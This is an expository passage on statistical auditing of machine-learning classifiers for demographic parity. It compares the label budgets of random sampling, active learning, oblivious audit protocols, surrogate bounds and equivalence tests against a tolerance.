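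No active method always had the lowest estimation error. At most budgets, either the new algorithm or CAL beat random sampling, but which of the two did better varied. Yan and Zhang also measured error in an unusual way, by drawing 500 models from the version space and averaging the distance between each model's gap and the true one. An auditor using random sampling would normally subtract one group's observed approval rate from the other's, and the experiment did not test that estimate. These results therefore support using the algorithm to limit what later models can do, but they provide little evidence about whether it estimates the current gap better than ordinary random sampling.

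### Updates that preserve the gap

Ajarra and Basu object that a manipulation-proof audit leaves the lender almost no room to change the model. They argue that the auditor needs about as many queries to estimate the gap as to reconstruct the model, so a lender who has to repeat every answer ends up with essentially the same model. They are right about the family that allows every pattern of decisions, where only 100 of the 1,000 decisions can change when ε = 0.05. The income cut-off can't move far either, since after four labels it can pass only about 60 applicants.

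But the objection doesn't apply to every family. Suppose the auditor knows that a lender always approves exactly half of each group, but not which half. The auditor then knows without any labels that the gap is zero, and it would stay zero even if the lender changed every decision. Yan and Zhang prove only that determining the gap never takes substantially more labels than learning the model with CAL. In cases like this one, it takes far fewer.

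In Ajarra and Basu's alternative, the lender tells the auditor which family its next model will come from, but doesn't have to reveal the old model's family. The auditor then looks for models in the new family whose gap matches the old model's, or comes as close as possible. A family is weakly auditable if a finite sample is enough to find one such model, to within ε and with failure probability α. It is strongly auditable if the auditor can find a set of models that is both correct, meaning every model in it has the right gap, and complete, meaning it includes all such models. No finite sample can reliably separate a model just inside the margin from one just outside it, so in practice the completeness requirement has to be loosened for models near the boundary.

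Finding one model with the right gap may not help the lender much. A rule that approves a random 60% of group 1 and a random 50% of group 0 has the old model's gap of 0.10, but it uses no information about whether people will repay. The complete set is more useful because the lender can search it for a model that also predicts well. The guarantee then depends on the lender deploying a model from the set, which an outside auditor can't confirm from a few answers.

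To measure how hard weak auditing is, Ajarra and Basu use the SP dimension, their adaptation of the VC dimension that merges patterns of decisions which treat the two groups in the same way. For a set of s inputs with s1 from group 1 and s0 from group 0, they reduce the number of patterns from 2^s to

2^s + s − 2^s1 − 2^s0.

The SP dimension is the base-2 logarithm of the largest such count. For linear classifiers with two features, s is 3, with two inputs from one group and one from the other, so the count is 8 + 3 − 4 − 2 = 5. The SP dimension is therefore about 2.3, compared with a VC dimension of 3.

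This saving almost disappears in larger families. With ten features, the VC dimension is 11 and the formula gives an SP dimension of about 10.9. By this formula, the two dimensions never differ by more than one when the set includes both groups. Ajarra and Basu also try to prove that the largest such set always includes both groups, but Yan and Zhang's example contradicts this. Every model in that example refuses group 0, so all the free decisions belong to group 1.

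Ajarra and Basu conclude that a family is weakly auditable if and only if its SP dimension is finite, and that the number of samples needed grows as SP/ε², up to a logarithmic factor. However, their proof of the lower bound only supports growth of order 1/ε, which is a hundred times smaller than 1/ε² at ε = 0.01. Their upper bound is very loose. With ten features, equal groups and ε = 0.05, it gives about 12 million samples using the stated constants.

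However, most of those samples don't need labels. An auditor who has the candidate models can run them on unlabelled applications and calculate their gaps without querying the lender. The auditor needs the lender's answers only to estimate the old model's gap, which takes about 1,500 random labels for a margin of 0.05, whatever the new family is. The SP dimension therefore seems to measure how many applications the auditor needs, and has little to do with how many labels are needed.

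Ajarra and Basu's experiments also used COMPAS and Student Performance. The audited model was a logistic regression, and the new family consisted of either neural networks or random forests, which combine many decision trees. An infinite family can't be checked one model at a time, so they drew a finite number of models and estimated the share with the right gap. In two of their settings, the true shares were 7.5% and 12.5%, and 200 labels were enough for accurate estimates. With 1,000 labels, the estimated share was always within half a percentage point of the true share.

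The share can be correct even if the method found the wrong models, since wrongly included models can offset wrongly excluded ones. The estimates of the gap were less accurate. With 1,000 labels, the error was 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on Student Performance, although the paper's text gives errors below 0.005. The COMPAS error is nearly half the regulator's tolerance in the running example.

### Measuring the change directly

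A simpler response to an update is to audit again, and the old labels can reduce the number of new ones needed. The auditor sends a random sample of the old inputs to the new model and compares each decision with the previous one. The old decisions work like a surrogate's predictions, so only the decisions that changed add uncertainty. If the update reverses 5% of decisions in each group, about 310 new labels are enough to estimate the change in the gap to within 0.05, compared with about 1,510 to estimate the new gap from scratch. The auditor adds the estimated change to the old estimate, so the result also includes the old estimate's error.

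This works only if the update didn't depend on which inputs the auditor had used. If the company knows those inputs, the new model may treat them differently from others, and the auditor should draw new ones. Even within a single audit, a company that can recognise the auditor's queries might answer them differently from those of real customers.

### Hiding the audited inputs from the company

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a protocol that hides the auditor's choice of inputs.

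1. The auditor and the company agree on a candidate set, which is larger than the audit requires and represents the people whom the model serves.
2. The company labels the whole set and commits to the answers by sending a cryptographic digest. The digest doesn't reveal the answers, but it lets the auditor detect any later change to them.
3. The auditor draws a random audit set from the candidates and retrieves only those answers, without the company learning which ones.
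4. The auditor calculates the gap and compares it with τ.

Step 3 uses private information retrieval. The auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the position of the desired answer and a 0 everywhere else. The company multiplies its table of answers by this list without decrypting it and returns the result, which the auditor decrypts to get the answer. A million yes-or-no labels fit into 128 kibibytes, and Godinot and colleagues measured about one millisecond per retrieval for a database of that size. The company has to run its model on the whole candidate set, but the auditor still sees only n labels.

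The main guarantee is that the audit set reflects all the committed answers. With probability at least 1 − α, the gap in the audit set is within

√(2 ln(4/α) / nmin)

of the gap in the candidate set, where nmin is the number of labels from the smaller group. With 200 labels per group and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.21, more than twice the 0.097 that the normal approximation gives. The formula is an ordinary sampling bound. The protocol's contribution is to make the bound apply even if the company would like to treat audited inputs differently.

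A company could still commit to false answers for the whole candidate set. To detect this, the auditor includes k check inputs for which they already know the model's real answer, for example from the company's public service. If a share r of the committed answers is false, the probability of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − qr)^k,

where q is the probability that the company can't recognise a check input. With q = 0.8 and 5% false answers, 10 checks catch the company about a third of the time and 50 checks about 87% of the time.

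Godinot and colleagues applied this formula to seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with audit sets half the size of the candidate sets. The table gives the calculated probability of detection with 50 checks for three of these combinations.

| Dataset and attribute | Ordinary audit | Hidden audit set |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit-card defaults, gender | 20% | 36% |
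| Hateful posts, language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection was so unlikely for the posts because the original gap was only 0.008 and the smaller group made up 8% of the candidates. Very few false answers would be enough to conceal that gap.

The improvement in the table may be too large. The calculation for the ordinary audit assumes that the company conceals half of its gap, but the numbers of false answers reported for the hidden audit set match concealing the entire gap in all seven cases. Concealing the entire gap roughly doubles the share of false answers and therefore the chance of detection. The comparison also relies on a theorem that gives a number of false answers sufficient to pass with a chosen probability. Godinot and colleagues interpret this number as a minimum, but a smaller number might also be enough, which would make detection less likely than the table shows.

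The protocol also depends on a regulator who can require the company to take part, and on a candidate set that resembles the real applicants. It protects only the answers the company gives during the audit. If the company updates its model the next day, the committed answers still describe the old model, and the auditor has to run the protocol again.

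## Auditing when the model family is unknown

Few lenders would let an outsider confirm which family their model belongs to, and for a large neural network, knowing the family would hardly help. Four recent methods are designed to use fewer labels than random sampling without knowing the family. Each relies on some other assumption about the model, because no method can beat random sampling in the worst case. An auditor therefore needs to know whether a method's interval still contains the true gap when its assumption is wrong. Random sampling with an equal split needs no such assumption, since its 95% margin is at most about 1.96/√n for any model.

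### Writing the gap as a Fourier coefficient

*Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) describes a classifier by how its decisions vary with each feature and each combination of features. Suppose every feature takes the value +1 or −1, and the decision is +1 for an approval and −1 for a refusal. Any classifier can then be written as a weighted sum of products of features, and the weights are its Fourier coefficients. If all combinations of feature values are equally common, the coefficient of a product is the average, over all combinations, of the decision multiplied by that product.

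Suppose a model has three features: group (+1 for group 1), income (+1 for high) and home (+1 for owners). It approves only people with a high income who belong to group 1 or own a home. Of the eight kinds of applicant, it approves two of the four in group 1 and one of the four in group 0, so the gap is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25.

| Product of features | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| None (the constant term) | −0.25 |
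| Group | 0.25 |
| Income | 0.75 |
| Home | 0.25 |
| Group × income | 0.25 |
| Group × home | −0.25 |
| Income × home | 0.25 |
| Group × income × home | −0.25 |

Because the two groups are equally large, the coefficient of the group feature equals the gap. The coefficient is half the average decision in group 1 minus half the average decision in group 0. The average decision in a group with approval rate p is 2p − 1, so the coefficient is p1 − p0. Reproducing the model exactly would require all eight coefficients, but computing the gap requires only this one.

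To estimate that coefficient, the auditor multiplies each label by +1 or −1 according to the person's group and averages the results. With equal numbers from the two groups, this is the same as subtracting one observed approval rate from the other, which is how random sampling estimates the parity gap.

The active part of the method searches for large coefficients using an algorithm by Goldreich and Levin. The search starts with all the coefficients in one bucket, splits the bucket by whether each coefficient's product includes the first feature, and uses queries to estimate the sum of squared coefficients in each half. It discards any bucket whose sum is too small, then splits the rest by the next feature. With 20 features there are over a million coefficients, but few buckets can remain after each round because the squares of all the coefficients add up to 1.

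This search helps when an auditor doesn't know which coefficients matter, but a parity auditor already knows they need the group coefficient, which may be small. Ajarra and colleagues set the smallest coefficient worth finding at 2√ε, where ε is the permitted error. With ε = 0.01, that threshold is 0.2, so the search would miss a group coefficient of 0.10.

They calculate the gap indirectly, from the probability that a random member of group 1 and a random member of group 0 get different decisions. Together with the overall approval rate and the group sizes, this probability does determine the gap through a quadratic equation. However, they equate this probability with the sum of the squared coefficients that involve the group, which is the share of applicants whose decision would change if only their group changed. In the example, that share is 0.25, while two random people from different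 groups get different decisions half the time. For a model that ignores the group and approves half of each group, the published equation gives a gap of 1.41, although the true gap is zero and no gap can exceed 1.

### What the Fourier bounds and experiments establish

The stated upper bound is of order (1/ε²) ln(4/α) labels, the same growth as for random sampling, so it would not show a reduction in labels even if the proof were correct. The proof relies on the mistaken identity, and it establishes that the quadratic has a real solution only when ε is above 0.125.

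The lower bound is of order α/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With ε and α both 0.05, that is about 20 labels. The bound falls as the auditor demands more certainty (a smaller α), although the number of labels needed rises. The derivation also divides by (1 − 2w)², where w is group 1's share of the population. With equal groups, the bound would therefore be infinite, but random sampling needs only finitely many labels. Yan and Zhang's lower bound, which is of order min(d, 1/ε²), is a better guide.

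In the experiments, the method had a lower average error than random sampling for all nine combinations of dataset and model. With logistic regression, the error fell from 0.077 to 0.006 on COMPAS, from 0.132 to 0.030 on the student data, and from 0.254 to 0.220 on the drug consumption data. The plots covered budgets of 200 to 1,000 labels.

The figures for random sampling are hard to believe. With 200 labels split equally between the two groups, its average error should be at most 0.056. One reported error, 0.225, is what an auditor would expect from about 13 labels. The same pair of errors, 0.077 and 0.006, appears for three different combinations, which suggests a copying mistake. On the drug data, both methods' errors stayed above 0.2 at every budget, so sampling noise can't be the main cause. Perhaps the queries came from a different population than the one used to compute the true gap.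 These results are weak evidence that the method saves labels.

The interval can also fail if the auditor wrongly assumes that all combinations of features are equally common. In the lender's case, group 1 makes up 80% of applicants, and the average product of decision and group is 0.16, while the true gap is 0.10. With 1,600 labels from random applicants, a 95% interval around that average would contain the true gap in only about a third of audits, and more labels would lower that share. The auditor can fix this by averaging decisions within each group, which again is ordinary sampling.

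Ajarra and colleagues also propose letting a company change its model freely as long as it preserves the constant term and every coefficient that involves the group, since the gap then stays the same. This condition is stricter than necessary. In the three-feature example, 56 of the 256 possible models have a gap of 0.25, but only three meet the condition.

### Bounding a disparity with surrogates

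*Audit Me If You Can* presents the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA), which works on language models that return scores, such as a comment's toxicity. BAFA replaces the unknown model family with surrogate models that the auditor can train on an ordinary graphics card.

1. Query a small starting sample that includes both groups.
2. Train two surrogates, each based on the small language model BERT, to match every score seen so far to within a fixed tolerance. One surrogate must make the disparity as large as possible, and the other as small as possible.
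3. If the two disparities differ by at most 2ε, report the midpoint and stop.
4. Otherwise, query the inputs on which the two surrogates disagree most, and return to step 2.

The disparity here is the difference between two groups' AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If a moderation model ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one 90% of the time for one group and 76% for another, the gap is 0.14.

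The researchers tested BAFA on two pools of about 50,000 texts. The first held online comments, scored by a model deliberately biased to have a gap of about 0.14. The second held short biographies, and the commercial model GPT-4.1-mini scored how well each person fitted an occupation. That model's gaps were between about 0.02 and 0.045. The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below ε.

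| Method | Comments, ε = 0.05 | Comments, ε = 0.02 | Biographies, ε = 0.05 | Biographies, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAFA | 80 | 144 | 148 | 340 |
| Surrogate bounds without chosen queries | 137 | 457 | 210 | 512 |
| Stratified random sampling | 452 | 5,956 | 212 | 1,748 |

The second row separates the two sources of the saving. On the comments with ε = 0.02, surrogates alone cut the number of queries by a factor of 13, and choosing the queries cut it by another factor of three. Zrnic and Candès also found that a surrogate's predictions saved more than the choice of inputs. The total 41-fold saving is very uncertain because the 95% interval for random sampling's query count runs from 1,268 to 7,652.

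The biography results are less impressive than they look because the true gaps are only 0.02 to 0.045. An auditor who made no queries and always reported a gap of zero would already meet the looser target. After 250 queries, BAFA's average error was 0.022, about half the 0.043 for stratified sampling but still about as large as the smallest gaps. In the first 100 to 120 queries, BAFA did worse than random sampling.

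An average error of 0.02 is also a much weaker standard than a 95% margin of 0.02. If errors are normally distributed, it corresponds to a 95% margin of about 0.05. If ε = 0.02 referred to average error, the lender's auditor would need only about 1,560 random labels, instead of about 9,400 for a 95% margin. A real auditor also can't observe the average error, so they have to use the width of the interval to decide when to stop.

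### Whether the surrogate interval can be trusted

A version space gives a valid range only if it contains the audited model and the auditor finds its most extreme members. BAFA can't ensure either. BERT may not be able to imitate a much larger model, and training may find surrogates that are less extreme than others that fit equally well. Either failure makes the interval too narrow.

A network as flexible as BERT could in principle match 144 scores and assign almost any score to the other 49,856 texts. If training found the most extreme surrogates, the interval would therefore stay very wide. It narrows because training tends to produce models that give similar texts similar scores. BAFA thus in effect assumes that the audited model's scores vary across texts in much the same way as a trained BERT's do.

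On the comments, where the audited model was itself a variant of BERT, the interval contained the true gap 95.4% of the time with the method described here and 99.9% of the time with a more elaborate way of choosing queries. On the biographies, coverage was lower, though the interval's average miss was below 0.02. A miss of that size could still matter a great deal, because the true gap may itself be only 0.02. The researchers advise treating the interval as a proxy, not a guarantee, when the surrogate and the audited model have different designs.

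BAFA may choose good queries even while its interval is unreliable. A surrogate took 500 to 750 queries to imitate the audited model reliably, but the auditor can pick useful queries as long as the two surrogates rank the inputs sensibly.

### From ranking quality to approval rates

The same procedure could bound a parity gap with a simpler objective. One surrogate would maximise the difference in approval rates and the other would minimise it, so the auditor wouldn't need true outcomes or comparisons between pairs of texts. Each disagreement between the surrogates would also contribute a known amount to the range of possible gaps. For example, if one surrogate approves 65% of the lender's group 1 and 45% of group 0, while the other approves 55% of each, the possible gap runs from 0 to 0.20.

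If the surrogates disagree on as few applicants as possible, they disagree on 80 people in group 1 and 20 in group 0. Each of these people adds 1/800 to the range if they are in group 1 and 1/200 if they are in group 0. Labeling the 20 people in group 0 would therefore halve the range, if retraining didn't change the other predictions. An auditor adapting BAFA to parity should weight each disagreement by how much it adds to the range, instead of looking only at the disagreement's size.

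The query counts in the table are for a gap in AUC and do not apply to a gap in approval rates. The two gaps have different sampling errors, and a model can have one without the other. For example, a lender that approves exactly the people who would repay ranks both groups perfectly, yet its approval rates for the two groups may differ by 0.10. BAFA also learns from scores, which constrain a surrogate more tightly than yes-or-no decisions do, so its bounds would probably shrink more slowly if a system returned only decisions.

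### Asking only for comparisons between groups

In the bias-probe method of Ajarra and Basu, the auditor queries pairs of applicants, one from each group. The answer is +1 if the model approves only the person from group 1, −1 if it approves only the person from group 0, and 0 if it approves both or neither. The average answer is Δ no matter how the auditor pairs the applicants, as long as each group's members appear in their normal proportions.

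The pairing does affect the precision, since the variance of one answer is

Pr(the two decisions differ) − Δ².

With random pairs, the lender's decisions differ half the time and the variance is 0.49, so a 95% margin of error of 0.05 requires about 750 pairs. Each pair uses two of the model's decisions, so the total is about 1,500 labels, which matches the familiar requirement.

An auditor could reduce the variance by sorting each group by income and pairing people at the same percentile. If the decisions then differ in only 20% of pairs, the variance falls to 0.19 and about 290 pairs are enough. The interval remains valid even if income is unrelated to approval, because a poor pairing only makes it wider. But if the auditor matched people with equal incomes and left out anyone without a match, they would measure the gap among matched people, which may not equal Δ.

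Ajarra and Basu go further with an algorithm called ALeBi, which tries to learn the whole comparison function so that it can predict the answer for pairs it hasn't queried. This brings back a family of possible models, since the algorithm needs to know which comparison functions are possible. Their lower bound on the number of queries is of order

max{ ((1 − 2α)/(1 − α)) × min(s, 1/(2ε)), (1 − 2ε − 2α(1 − ε)) × D }.

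Here s is the star number, now counted over pairs instead of single inputs. D is the Daniely–Shwartz dimension, which extends the VC dimension to functions with more than two possible outputs. When ε and α are both 0.05, the first term is at most about 9 and the second is about 0.8D.

The second term grows without bound as the model family becomes more flexible, yet about 770 random pairs are enough to estimate the gap with a margin of 0.05 for any model. The result must therefore concern the harder task of learning the comparisons themselves, not just estimating the gap. Learning the comparisons also shows where the disparity arises.

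ALeBi needs at most on the order of N = (D + ln(4/α))/ε queries, and fewer if the star number is small. With D = 3 and the same ε and α, N is about 148, and a star number of 3 reduces the number of queries to about 30, ignoring constant factors. With D = 100, N would be over 2,000, and averaging random pairs would take fewer queries. If the true comparisons lie outside the family, the learned function can be wrong about many pairs and the guarantee no longer applies, but the plain average of random pairs is still valid.

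### Probes with many groups

With k groups, each query contains one person from every group and returns all the pairwise differences between their decisions. Ten groups therefore give 45 differences from ten decisions. Estimating all 45 gaps to within 0.05 with 95% confidence overall takes about 2,100 such queries, or 21,000 decisions, under a simple correction for multiple comparisons. ALeBi's upper bound extends to any number of groups, but the star number and dimension then describe comparisons among all k groups at once, and both can change with k.

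The method is also meant to protect the company's model, because the auditor never sees an individual decision. With two groups this protection is only partial, since half of the lender's random pairs would return +1 or −1, which reveals both decisions. With ten groups and approval rates near 50%, the differences reveal all ten decisions in every query except the 0.2% where all ten agree.

Ajarra and Basu prove that choosing a limited set of queries to identify the model is NP-complete, meaning that no known efficient algorithm can solve every case. An auditor with a larger budget may still be able to identify the model. Once they know of one person in group 0 whom the model refuses, they could pair that person with anyone in group 1 to learn the model's decision about the second person. Ajarra and Basu make this harder by requiring the auditor to fix the pairing rule before the audit.

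Probes can also show where a disparity occurs. The auditor might find that the model favours group 1 mainly when both applicants earn about $40,000. Locating a disparity this way takes far more data than estimating the overall gap. If the auditor divides incomes into ten bands, there are 100 combinations of bands, so 1,000 random pairs leave about ten for each. The margin for one combination would be about 0.43, so the auditor could conclude little about it.

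### Training a network to estimate the gap

In their comparison of queries and model access, Goyal and colleagues used a population of example models in place of a known family. They trained networks to estimate the gap on 1,155 of the 1,650 small classifiers, tuned the networks on 242 and tested them on 253. Each network returned a single number, the estimated absolute gap.

The researchers trained each classifier on its own random data, in which about 20% of people were in group 1. They varied the gaps by adding a term to the training objective that either penalised or rewarded a difference between the groups. They then measured every classifier's gap on the same artificial population of applicants.

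The network can work with few queries because it learns what gaps are typical and which patterns of answers go with them. If a model approves exactly half of each group, simple averages from four labels have an average error of about 0.38, which falls to 0.08 with 100 labels. Over the same range, the error of a network with at least 10,000 parameters fell by only between 0.04 and 0.10. Its error with four labels was presumably much smaller than that of simple averages, since it could output a typical gap even without queries.

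A larger network reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, so network size also mattered more than access to the classifier's internals. The smallest networks could not use 100 queries. With that many queries, the input had 5,450 numbers, because it included the distance between every pair of queries, and the parameter limit left only one neuron per layer.

Access mattered much more in a second experiment, in which the network had to detect whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The network did no better than chance when given only the model's decisions. Its performance improved when the auditor could also see the score, the last internal layer and the first one. So an auditor might accept black-box access for estimating the gap but ask for more access when they suspect false answers.

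The simulation gave the network an important advantage. For each number of queries, the researchers drew 500 sets of inputs and used the same sets for all the classifiers, including those in the test, so a network could learn what the answers to those particular inputs imply about the gap. Real auditors could also fix their queries in advance, but a company that found the list could prepare for it. The experiment doesn't show how well the network would do with new inputs or another population of applicants.

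The method does not provide an interval for its estimate. An auditor could construct one by choosing one query set for each of the 253 test classifiers, recording the errors, and using the twelfth-largest error as the margin. This interval would cover the true gap at least 95% of the time if the audited model came from the same population as the test classifiers, but a bank's model does not. If the bank's model rejects applicants with a rare combination of features that no classifier in the training set treated specially, the network may output a typical gap, and an interval with the usual margin may miss the true one.

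### Checking an estimate with random labels

An auditor who doubts one of these assumptions could set aside some random labels as a test, but a small test can't confirm a precise estimate. With 200 random labels, the lender's auditor has a margin of error of 0.137, so BAFA's estimate could be wrong by 0.10 and still fall within that margin. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes about 1,500 labels, and with that many the auditor can report the test's estimate instead of BAFA's.

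It is usually better to use labels from randomly chosen inputs to correct a surrogate's predictions than to test its final estimate. BAFA allows this correction because its surrogates make a prediction for every input, but the correction needs new labels because BAFA doesn't choose which inputs to label at random. Goyal and colleagues' network predicts only the gap, so there are no individual predictions to correct.

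## Tolerance thresholds and the labels needed to declare parity

A regulator usually wants a verdict as well as an estimate. Many audits reach one by testing whether the two approval rates differ at all. The auditor calculates the probability that a model with no gap would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. If that probability is below 5%, the difference is statistically significant and the model fails. Otherwise the auditor reports "no significant difference", which is easy to mistake for a finding of parity.

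### Why "no significant difference" does not establish parity

If a model passes whenever its observed gap is not statistically significant, companies have an incentive to keep audits small, because small audits often miss large gaps. With 100 labels split equally between the groups, the observed gap has to exceed about 0.19 to be significant. The lender's model has a true gap of 0.10, twice the tolerance, and would pass about 83% of such audits. With 40 labels, a model that approves 65% of one group and 35% of the other would pass about half the time.

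A test's power is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size, and real audits often have low power. In *KAISEN*'s (2026) benchmark of clinical risk models, the median subgroup had 308 patients and the smallest had 30. The study estimated that detecting an equal opportunity gap of 0.05 with 80% power takes about 8,000 patients per group. That figure is rough, since the paper's own simulation gives 73% power with that many patients. A statistical parity audit needs fewer people, but with 308 in each group and approval rates near 50%, it would have 80% power only for gaps of about 0.11 or more.

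In very small groups, no result can be statistically significant. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how high a group's refusal rate must be for a test to detect a disparity. The lender refuses 42% of all applicants, so the probability of it refusing all three members of a three-person group by chance is 0.42³, or 7.4%. Even a 100% refusal rate in that group would therefore not be significant at the 5% level.

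A very large audit, by contrast, can fail a model whose gap is well within the tolerance. With 100,000 labels, a model with a gap of 0.01 would fail almost 90% of the time. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) criticises significance tests because a model passes by default when data are scarce and fails for any non-zero gap in large administrative datasets.

### Two burdens of proof

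Both problems arise because the test compares the gap with zero. An auditor who compares it with τ instead has to decide whether to require proof that the gap is within τ or proof that it exceeds τ.

To accuse the lender, the auditor has to show that |Δ| > τ. The test assumes that the gap is within the tolerance, and the auditor declares a violation only if the data are hard to reconcile with that assumption. A compliant model is hardest to distinguish from a violating one when its gap is exactly τ, so the auditor sets the test to accuse such a model at most 5% of the time. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) develops a test of this kind that also allows unequal limits, such as −0.02 and 0.05.

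To clear the lender, the auditor has to show that |Δ| < τ. Here the test starts from the assumption that the gap is at least τ in one direction or the other. Statisticians call this an equivalence test, and the usual version consists of two one-sided tests. Let s be the standard error of the estimated gap. The auditor declares parity only if both of these hold:

Δ̂ + 1.645s < τ and Δ̂ − 1.645s > −τ.

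The first condition rules out a gap of τ or more in favour of group 1, and the second rules out one in favour of group 0. Each test has a 5% error rate, and using both keeps the chance of clearing an unfair model at 5% or less. The true gap can't favour both groups at once, so at most one of the two assumptions being tested is true, and the auditor makes this mistake only by wrongly rejecting that one.

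The auditor can reach either verdict from a single 90% interval, Δ̂ ± 1.645s. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% outside its own end. If the whole interval is above τ or below −τ, the auditor declares a violation. If the whole interval is between −τ and τ, they declare parity. If it contains either limit, the audit is inconclusive. The table shows example results for τ = 0.05, assuming an equal split and an observed approval rate of 50% in group 0.

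| Labels | Estimated gap | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00 | −0.164 to 0.164 | No | Inconclusive |
| 2,400 | 0.01 | −0.024 to 0.044 | No | Parity |
| 2,400 | 0.06 | 0.027 to 0.093 | Yes | Inconclusive |
| 2,400 | 0.10 | 0.067 to 0.133 | Yes | Violation |
| 40,000 | 0.02 | 0.012 to 0.028 | Yes | Parity |

In the first row, the auditor can't declare parity even though the two observed rates are identical. When approval rates are near 50%, no audit with fewer than about 1,080 labels can declare parity, because 1.645s is then larger than 0.05. The typical budget of 1,000 calls is therefore too small to declare parity for any such model at this tolerance, unless the auditor reduces the variance with a surrogate or a similar method.

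Reporting an inconclusive verdict seems better than forcing a decision. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes repeated audits of the same models under different numerical settings. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose 95% interval contained the limit of 0.05 changed with the settings, while none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did. The researchers made this split after seeing the results, and many of the verdicts share the same records, so the contrast is suggestive and not a formal test. Equivalence verdicts were less stable, and some changed even when the interval excluded 0.05.

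The burden of proof determines who benefits from an inconclusive audit. A small label budget helps the company if the regulator has to prove a violation, whereas a company that has to prove parity has a reason to supply more labels. Singh and colleagues recommend requiring proof of a violation in external audits and suggest that internal auditors may prefer to require proof of parity. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes "violation certification", which limits false accusations, from "sensitivity screening", which limits missed violations. Sensitivity screening is meant for early warnings, which can reasonably rest on weaker evidence than fines.

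### How many labels a verdict takes

Singh and colleagues give a formula for the number of labels needed to prove a violation. It applies when the auditor fixes the number in advance and tests once. Suppose the gap favours group 1, and write zq for the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q. The auditor declares a violation if

Δ̂ > τ + z₁₋α s.

If the true gap is exactly τ, this happens with probability α. If the true gap is larger, the auditor wants to detect it with probability 1 − β, where β is the probability of missing the violation. The estimates are centred on Δ, so the cut-off has to be at least z₁₋β standard errors below Δ:

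τ + z₁₋α s ≤ Δ − z₁₋β s.

Rearranging gives s ≤ (Δ − τ)/(z₁₋α + z₁₋β). If a share w of the labels goes to group 1, then s² = V/n, where V = σ1²/w + σ0²/(1 − w). Substituting this gives

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² V / (Δ − τ)².

With α = 0.05 and 80% power, the two values are 1.645 and 0.842, and the square of their sum is about 6.18. For the lender, V is 0.98 with an equal split, which is almost identical to Neyman allocation here. The auditor therefore needs 6.18 × 0.98/0.05², or about 2,400 labels.

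The number of labels needed is so sensitive to the gap because the formula divides by the squared distance between the gap and the tolerance. If the lender's gap were 0.07, the distance would be 0.02 and the auditor would need about 15,000 labels. The same formula applies to proving parity, with τ − |Δ| as the distance. But if the true gap is near zero, the auditor needs somewhat more labels, because they have to rule out violations in both directions. The table gives the labels needed at τ = 0.05 if the model approves 50% of group 0.

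| True gap | Correct verdict | Labels for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Parity | 3,400 |
| 0.02 | Parity | 6,900 |
| 0.03 | Parity | 15,000 |
| 0.04 | Parity | 62,000 |
| 0.06 | Violation | 61,000 |
| 0.07 | Violation | 15,000 |
| 0.10 | Violation | 2,400 |
| 0.20 | Violation | 250 |

When the gap is exactly 0.05, no number of labels is enough to determine reliably whether it is within tolerance. Showing that a model with no gap is within tolerance takes more labels than showing that the lender's gap exceeds it, because a gap of zero is only 0.05 from each limit and the auditor has to rule out gaps beyond both.

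These figures use the one-sided quantile, 1.645. The formula printed by Singh and colleagues uses the two-sided quantile, z₁₋α/2, which is 1.96 at α = 0.05, even though their hypothesis is one-sided. With that quantile, the lender's auditor would need about 3,100 labels for a gap of 0.10 and 19,000 for a gap of 0.07, and would falsely accuse a model whose gap equals the tolerance only 2.5% of the time. The two-sided quantile is right when τ is zero and the auditor would accuse a company of favouring either group, because chance differences in both directions then lead to false accusations.

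The earlier figure of 6,000 labels for the same lender was higher because it came from a stricter standard, with a false-accusation rate of 2.5% and a power of 97.5%. An auditor who uses only 2,400 labels will miss the lender's violation in one audit out of five.

Singh and colleagues' worked example uses an income model that gives a favourable prediction to 44% of white people and 35% of Black people. With a tolerance of zero, they calculate that the test needs 855 labels. A tolerance of 0.05 would raise this to about 4,000, because the test would have to detect a difference of 0.04 instead of 0.09.

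They also take the presumed gap from the model's own test data, which a black-box auditor doesn't have. Guessing the gap is risky. If the auditor plans for a gap of 0.10 and the true gap is 0.07, 2,400 labels give a power of only about 25%. It is safer to plan for the smallest gap the regulator would be unwilling to miss, which the regulator can set as a matter of policy before anyone queries the model.

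The number of labels needed is proportional to V. With the 90%-accurate surrogate, for example, the requirement for the lender falls from about 2,400 labels to 990, not counting the labels used to train the surrogate.

### Differences and ratios

A regulator can also set a threshold on the ratio of the approval rates. The lender's gap exceeds the tolerance of 0.05, but its ratio of 0.83 passes a minimum of 0.80. A model that approves 3% of one group and 2% of the other has a gap of only 0.01, which is within the tolerance, but its ratio of 0.67 is below the minimum.

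A minimum ratio of 0.80 allows a gap of up to a fifth of the higher rate, which equals the 0.05 limit on the difference when the higher rate is 25%. Above that rate, the limit on the difference is stricter, and below it, the limit on the ratio is stricter. The better choice depends on what is at stake. The difference measures how many decisions are affected. In the 3% and 2% case, closing the gap would require approving ten more people out of every 1,000 in the second group. The ratio compares individual applicants' chances, and in this case an applicant from the first group is one and a half times as likely to be approved as one from the second.

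The ratio also depends on which decision the auditor counts. If a model approves 96% of one group and 90% of the other, the ratio of approval rates is 0.94, which looks close to parity. But the refusal rates are 4% and 10%, so members of the second group are two and a half times as likely to be refused. The difference in rates is 0.06 whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* sets limits on both the ratio of prices and the difference in dollars, and a pricing model passes only if equivalence tests show that it is within both. Neither the lender nor the 3% and 2% model would pass under such a rule.

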